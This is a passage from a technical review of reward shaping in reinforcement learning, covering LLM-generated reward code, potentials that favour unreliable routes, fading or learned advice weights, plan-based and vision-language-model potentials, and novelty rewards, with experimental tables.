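| Find a key and open a door, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Find a key and open a door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Search rooms along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

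On the first, fourth and fifth tasks, agents did worse with the model's first attempt at a bonus than with no bonus. In the larger key-and-door task, success depended far more on the quality of the generated code than on chance in training. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions but 0.3 across repeated runs with the same one.

Wang and colleagues found two common faults. One, which they call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards on many steps outweigh the reward for finishing. In one case, the code gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1, about as much as the reward for completing the task. The agent learned to walk in circles, much like the simulated bicycle of 1998, and succeeded in about 5% of episodes. The other fault was misreading the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.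 More rarely, the bonus was too small to have any effect.

Flooding is a fault in the form of the bonus, while a misreading is closer to a wrong plan. The model was not required to write potential-based shaping code, so its bonus could have changed which policy was best.

The researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and gave the model the results, with a warning about the likely fault, so that it could revise its code. For example, a high average reward with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about flooding. The model could make up to three revisions.

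The warnings account for only part of the improvement in the table. When the model received the test results and a fixed list of common faults, but no specific warning, agents reached 87.6% on the larger key-and-door task and 70.7% on the corridor task. With the test results alone, they reached 68.6% and 11.5%. In a stricter comparison, three language models had the same list and a full description of the environment from their first attempts. Revision then made no statistically significant difference for any of them on either task.

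Automatic warnings can also be wrong. In simulated running and hopping tasks, episodes have no defined success, so the success rate was always zero and the flooding warning appeared every time. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. To detect misleading guidance during training, a designer therefore needs a measure of success separate from the bonus.

### Paths that seldom work

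None of the failures above came from a path that exists but rarely works. P4P's tests varied the size of the bonus, and no published experiment appears to vary the probability that the shortest path works while keeping its length fixed.

The closest set-up is in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024). For short tasks, the researchers had a language model plan for a simplified version in which each action has only one possible outcome, then used the plan to set potentials for the original task, where outcomes are random. Without checks, the model's plans consistently failed to reach the goal even in the simplified version and were useless as guidance. The researchers therefore added a program that rejected impossible actions and prompted the model to choose again.

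Shaping based on the model's plans made several learning algorithms considerably faster, so a plan that ignores chance can still be useful. But the checking program tested only whether an action was possible, not how often it would succeed, so the gains don't show how unreliable a planned route can become before the bonus does more harm than good.

In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) use the optimal value of each state in a simplified model as the potential. The model could be a simulator in which every movement works perfectly. They provide some evidence that errors in the model do limited harm, reporting only a slight drop in performance. However, their method has a safeguard that P4P lacks. It trains two learners on the same experience. One receives the bonus and chooses the actions, while the other learns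 only from the original reward and provides the final policy.

They also give an example of a small building where the layout alone shows that the agent should avoid one room, but the transition probabilities are needed to tell whether the best route passes through another.

Three other studies include randomness, but none tests a shortest-path potential that favors an unreliable route. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their automaton-based potentials in a grid where every move had a 10% chance of slipping, which makes all routes about equally unreliable per step. Co-Reyes and colleagues varied the chance that deer and other moving things take a random step. A little randomness helped agents that trained without resets, because it exposed them to more situations, and a lot of it helped less. This randomness affected the agent's surroundings rather than the reliability of a route. In the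 windy lava grids of Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, potentials led agents onto a route that seldom worked for them, which slowed learning, but those potentials came from misleading recordings rather than a shortest path.

A direct test could use the MiniGrid wall task with a second opening. The nearer opening would let the agent through with probability p, and the farther one would always work. Researchers could lower p from 1 to 0.01 without changing the map, so the optimistic potential would stay the same. At each value of p, they would need to compare agents using this potential with agents that get no bonus and agents using a potential based on the expected time to the goal. The last group is necessary because some agents in the original wall task failed even with an accurate potential.

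## Ways to guide a learner without limiting what it discovers

Until someone runs such a test, designers must choose their guidance without knowing how much harm an unreliable path will do, but they can choose a method that lets the agent recover from bad advice. The published trials of these methods mostly use advice that is wrong or noisy, so the two-route environment is useful again for working out what would happen when the advice's only flaw is that it is too optimistic about chance.

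### Fading the advice

One option is to keep the advice out of the reward and withdraw it over time. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, call this policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent keeps two tables. Q(s, a) estimates the return from the task's own reward, as it would without shaping, and A(s, a) estimates how much the agent would collect if the advice were a reward. When the agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest value of:

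Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight on the advice, ξ, starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent acts on the real reward alone, so the advice can take any form without changing which policy is best.

PIES replaced a 2015 method that turned arbitrary advice into a learned potential for each action. The 2015 method's proof of policy invariance contained a mistake. The potential shifts the learned Q-values by its current value rather than its initial value of zero, and this shift can differ between actions. Behboudian and colleagues showed the effect in a four-cell grid, with an adviser that gave +1 for moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when they started with 50% random moves. Adding the current potential back to the Q-values fixed this, but then good advice slowed learning.

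In the same grid, agents using PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad adviser, and with a good adviser they learned slightly faster than agents without advice. The gain was clearer on a 20-by-20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice. The best setting was 5 for the bad adviser, whose influence ended after a few episodes, and 50 for the good one. A designer who already knew whether the advice was good would not need protection from bad advice. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, add that PIES preserves the optimal policy only by not using the advice for part of the training.

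An unlikely path causes another problem because the agent may earn real reward on it before the advice disappears. In the two-route environment, suppose the advice favours the door, C is 5 and each episode lasts at most 20 steps. Five episodes at the door allow up to 95 pushes, which give an 85% chance of at least one success. After a success, the agent's Q-values favour the door even without the advice. With ε = 0.1, overturning that preference takes about 500 choices in S, compared with 540 under P4P's permanent bonus. Fading therefore helps most if the advice disappears before the agent's first success at the door.

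### Learning how much weight to give the advice

A schedule takes no account of whether the advice is working. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the agent learn a separate weight z for each state and action, so that it trains on:

r + z(s, a) f(s, a)

Here f is the designer's shaping reward. Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy on the combined reward. At the upper level, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the original reward. The hard part is working out how changing a weight would change the policy. Hu and colleagues give three approximations: feeding the weights to the policy as an input, tracing their effect through the latest policy update, and tracing it through all the earlier updates too.

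The weights can be negative, so the method can reverse harmful shaping rewards. With P4P's potentials in the two-route environment, a weight of −1 on both first steps would turn the door's bonus of 0.475 into a penalty and the corridor's penalty of 1.425 into a bonus. Hu and colleagues report that, in tests on pole balancing and simulated robots, their algorithms used helpful shaping rewards, ignored unhelpful ones and sometimes turned harmful ones into useful guidance.

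The method has two drawbacks. A potential-based bonus whose weight varies from state to state is no longer exactly potential-based, so it is no longer guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The method also evaluates the bonus by the original reward, which is scarce in the tasks where designers most want shaping. In the pole-balancing task, the agent receives −1 whenever the pole falls, so a beginner gets frequent feedback. In the two-route environment, an agent that has never got out has a return of zero whatever the weights are, so the upper level has no basis for adjusting them. If the agent's first successes come at the door, the weights may even shift further towards the door until the agent has tried the corridor often enough to compare the two.

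### Potentials for long and faulty plans

Another approach keeps the potential fixed but gives it a shape that makes mistakes in a plan easier to overcome. In ordinary plan-based shaping, the potential rises by the same amount with each completed step. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the per-step penalty can outweigh this rise late in a long plan. They make the potential grow exponentially instead:

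Φ(s) = R × bᵏ / bᴾ

R is the reward for reaching the goal, k is the number of plan steps completed and P is the number of steps in the plan. The base b must be greater than 1/γ, or completing a step would not earn a positive bonus.

To compare the two shapes, they calculated how long an agent can go on searching after completing a plan step before its discounted bonuses since that step, including the one for completing it, add up to less than zero. For a move from potential Φ₁ to Φ₂, the answer is log(Φ₁/Φ₂)/log γ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this gives:

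| Plan step just completed | Linear potential | Exponential, b = 2 | Exponential, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 68 | 68 | 344 |
| 6th | 17 | 68 | 344 |
| 11th | 8 | 68 | 344 |
| 16th | 5 | 68 | 344 |

Müller and colleagues used b = 32 in four tasks, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each method. In one task, an agent had to find keys, unlock two doors and recharge itself on the way to a goal. When the plan contained ten useless steps, agents with the linear potential never succeeded in any test, while those with the exponential potential did better than all the other methods. In a task based on Minecraft, the agent could not carry out the plan's steps in the order listed because it could hold only one item of each kind. All ten agents with the exponential potential solved this task reliably after 150,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning never did, and only one agent with the linear potential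 succeeded, unreliably and near the end of training.

The agents coped with the impossible order because they could skip a plan step and still earn the bonus for a later one. In the maze with false flags, by contrast, one missing flag ended all later guidance. Skipping should also help with an improbable step, if the reliable route rejoins the plan later.

If the plan's last step before the goal is to reach a door that seldom opens, the agent has no later step to skip to. With the 344 steps in the table, it would have ample time to keep pushing the door. This is useful when the door is the only way out, but wastes time when there is a corridor next to it.

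The shape also makes early bonuses tiny. In a ten-step plan with b = 32, the first step has a potential of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the goal reward. A tabular ε-greedy agent, like those in the tests, can still follow such a bonus because it only compares table entries. A neural network probably could not detect it.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

If the agent's value estimates improve with experience, a potential based on them should improve too. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the same formula as SLOPE, the robot method with mildly optimistic estimates, but without the added optimism:

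Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

The potential changes with every update. Many existing algorithms need only a one-line code change to use the method. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for suitable η, the estimates converge to Q*(s, a) minus η/(1 + η) times V*(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action does not change.

But the proof covers positive η only below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.005, and the final potential is then at most 0.5% of V*. In tests on 40 Atari games, the researchers used values from 0.5 to 10. The proof would cover 0.5 only if γ were below 1/3, and it cannot cover the other values, which were all at least 1. An η of about 2 gave the best overall results. The game-by-game comparison favours the method because it compares the best of six η values for each game with a single baseline.

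If the table starts at zero, the potential is zero everywhere until the agent finds its first reward, so the method cannot help the agent find the goal. After that, it reinforces whatever route the agent has found. Suppose an agent with η = 2 and α = 0.2 succeeds at the door once, which raises its estimate for pushing to 0.2. The next time it moves from S to the door, its estimate for that move rises to 0.114, compared with 0.038 without the bonus. An early success in the corridor gets the same boost. Since most unshaped agents learn the corridor first, this would usually help in this environment, but it would make an unlucky start worse.

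Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that policy invariance holds for potentials that change during learning. If a potential changes on a schedule set in advance, adding time to the state is enough for the usual argument to work. If it depends on the agent's own estimates or stored experience, the argument holds only for a much larger process that includes the agent's internal state, and this doesn't imply that the original task's optimal policies stay the same. A designer can hold the potential fixed for long stretches, so that the agent faces a series of ordinary potential-based tasks, but no theorem shows how often the potential can change before learning becomes unstable.

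### Potentials from a vision-language model

A designer who cannot write down a distance can ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* presents a method that works as follows:

1. The agent explores without guidance and stores images of what it sees.
2. The program picks random pairs of images and asks the model which of the two is closer to a goal described in words.
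3. A smaller network learns to give each image a score that fits these answers. The program converts the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, and uses zero wherever an episode ends.
4. As the agent reaches new places, the program asks about new pairs, retrains the network and recalculates the stored bonuses.

The upper limit of 0.9 keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive, since the goal is worth 1. The researchers used two models small enough to run on a single graphics card and tested the method on simulated robot arms. To measure accuracy, they asked the models about 10,000 ordered pairs of images for each task. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

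| Task | Correct answers | Learning compared with no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and ahead of a hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

On the last four tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order of the images. Even so, answers only a little better than chance were enough to speed up learning. A comparison method that used the learned score directly as a reward interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The difference supports the potential-based form, which limits how long a wrong score can affect learning.

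In another test on the door task, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a set rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate. Clear improvements began when 60% of the answers were correct. With fewer than half correct, agents did worse at first than agents without a bonus. Even when every answer was wrong, agents still learned the task and eventually overtook those without a bonus. The researchers suggest that even a misdirected bonus may make the agent explore more widely.

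The task's own reward corrected these mistakes. Asking the model more questions does not correct them if it keeps making the same error. The model also judges how close to the goal an image looks, which is another optimistic distance. An image of a robot hand on a jammed handle may look close to success, and it looks the same after fifty failed pulls, so new answers would keep the potential high however often the agent failed there. To learn from the failures, the program would have to tell the model how each attempt turned out or adjust the potential directly.

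### Rewarding novelty

Besides changing the advice, designers can add a novelty reward for unfamiliar places, which gives the agent a reason to try other routes. In a simple version, the agent earns α/n on its nth visit to a state within an episode. This helps when the advised path rarely works, because each failed push on the door leaves the agent in the same state, where the novelty reward shrinks. In the two-route environment with γ = 0.95, visiting the corridor's five states earns a total of 4.5α in discounted novelty reward, while going to the door and pushing it forever earns only 3.2α.

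Novelty rewards can distract an agent from its task, since it may delay reaching the goal to collect more of them. If the reward is for events the agent cannot predict, it may stay in front of a screen that shows random images. It may also keep trying an unreliable step. If the step works with probability p, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a step that works half the time and about 0.02 for one that works 2% of the time. Basing the reward on visit counts avoids rewarding the agent for randomness.

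*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) shows how to add novelty rewards without changing the optimal policy. The agent receives the rewards as usual, and they are all deducted on the last step of the episode, after adjusting for discounting. With γ = 0.9, suppose a three-step episode brings novelty rewards of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps. The last step then deducts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.45 − 1.45 = 0. The agent gains nothing from novelty in the long run, but it takes time to learn this and explores in the meantime.

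A more general version takes back each novelty reward after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. Forbes and colleagues prove that every bonus of this kind has a potential-based equivalent, and vice versa. The novelty reward must not depend on the agent's future actions, which excludes a few types. An optional adjustment subtracts the average novelty reward from each one given, so that the agent does not learn to treat the end of an episode as bad.

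They tested these versions on a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The next table shows how many steps, in millions, the agents took before their behaviour settled, and how long their episodes lasted after that. Novelty seldom changes which action is best in the mild setting (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99), but does so more often in the strong setting (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995).

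| Novelty reward | Mild: training steps | Mild: episode length | Strong: training steps | Strong: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never settled | 634.8 |
| Plain | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Paid back at the end, adjusted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Paid back at the end, not adjusted | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never settled | 634.7 |
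| Paid back after 10 steps, adjusted | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Paid back after 10 steps, not adjusted | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Paid back after 1 step, adjusted | 8.71 million | 36.9 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Paid back after 1 step, not adjusted | 5.39 million | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

In the strong setting, agents with plain novelty rewards took 62 steps to reach the goal, while agents that had each novelty reward deducted 10 steps later took about 38 and learned five times as fast. If the deduction is immediate, the agent soon learns to ignore novelty, and in the mild setting it learned more slowly than with no novelty reward at all. If the deduction comes only at the end, the agent may chase novelty for too long. One version never learned the task in the strong setting, even though the proof of policy invariance also covers it.

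A second experiment used a small grid beside a cliff, where plain Q-learning finds the shortest safe path in about 500 episodes without a novelty reward. Adding a standard novelty reward from a neural network delayed comparable results until about episode 4,000. The adjusted versions learned at nearly the same speed as plain Q-learning, so using them where no novelty reward is needed may slow learning only slightly.

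A designer could combine a novelty reward with a potential, and the sum would still preserve the optimal policy. The size of the bonus relative to the novelty reward would then matter a great deal, even though shrinking the bonus made almost no difference to the ε-greedy agent on its own. With P4P's potentials, an agent that enters the corridor loses 1.425 on the first step, which a novelty reward of 0.025 cannot offset. With c = 0.00001, the penalty is below 0.00003, so novelty can decide which route the agent tries.

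### Choosing and monitoring the guidance

Even rough knowledge of the probabilities can prevent the original mistake. Suppose the designer knows only that the door opens on at most 10% of pushes. Using 10%, five times the true rate, gives the door route a value of 0.66 from S, below the corridor's 0.774. The resulting potential favors the corridor from the start, and it never falls below the true value because 10% overestimates the door's chance of opening.

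A designer without such an estimate can have the program count, during training, how often the agent tries the next step on the advised path from each high-potential state and how often it succeeds. The program doesn't need the exact odds, only whether the door opens on more than 18% of pushes, the rate above which it is the better route. A door that good would fail 16 times in a row at most about 4% of the time, so 16 straight failures are a reasonable point at which to lower the potential there or make the agent try the alternative. The threshold should be higher in a large environment with many such states, since a few good steps will fail 16 times in a row by chance.

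The next table suggests a starting point for each kind of knowledge. The option for probabilities relies on corrections for expected time, the one for simulators on revised models, and the one for past data on causal limits. All three use information that an optimistic distance leaves out.

| What the designer has | Suitable guidance | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a list of possible steps | An admissible potential from the optimistic distance, plus a novelty reward that the agent pays back | Many attempts at steps that seldom work | Repeated failure at one high-potential state |
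| Rough probabilities | Expected time to the goal, using the highest plausible success rate for each step | An estimate for every doubtful step | Success rates outside the expected range |
| A simulator | Success rates measured in simulation, then expected times; a trial with and without the bonus | Computing time | A step that works in simulation but keeps failing in reality |
| Past data | Success rates from recorded attempts, or causal upper limits if earlier agents could see more than the learner | Little information about routes that few agents took | The learner does far worse than the recordings on the same route |
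| A person's advice or plan | PIES, or an exponential potential that lets the agent skip steps | Choosing how fast the advice fades, or the base b | Results improve as the advice fades, or the agent stays at one plan step |
| Images and a description of the goal | A potential from a vision-language model | Repeated queries to the model | Answers no better than chance on a test sample, or a high score that survives repeated failures |
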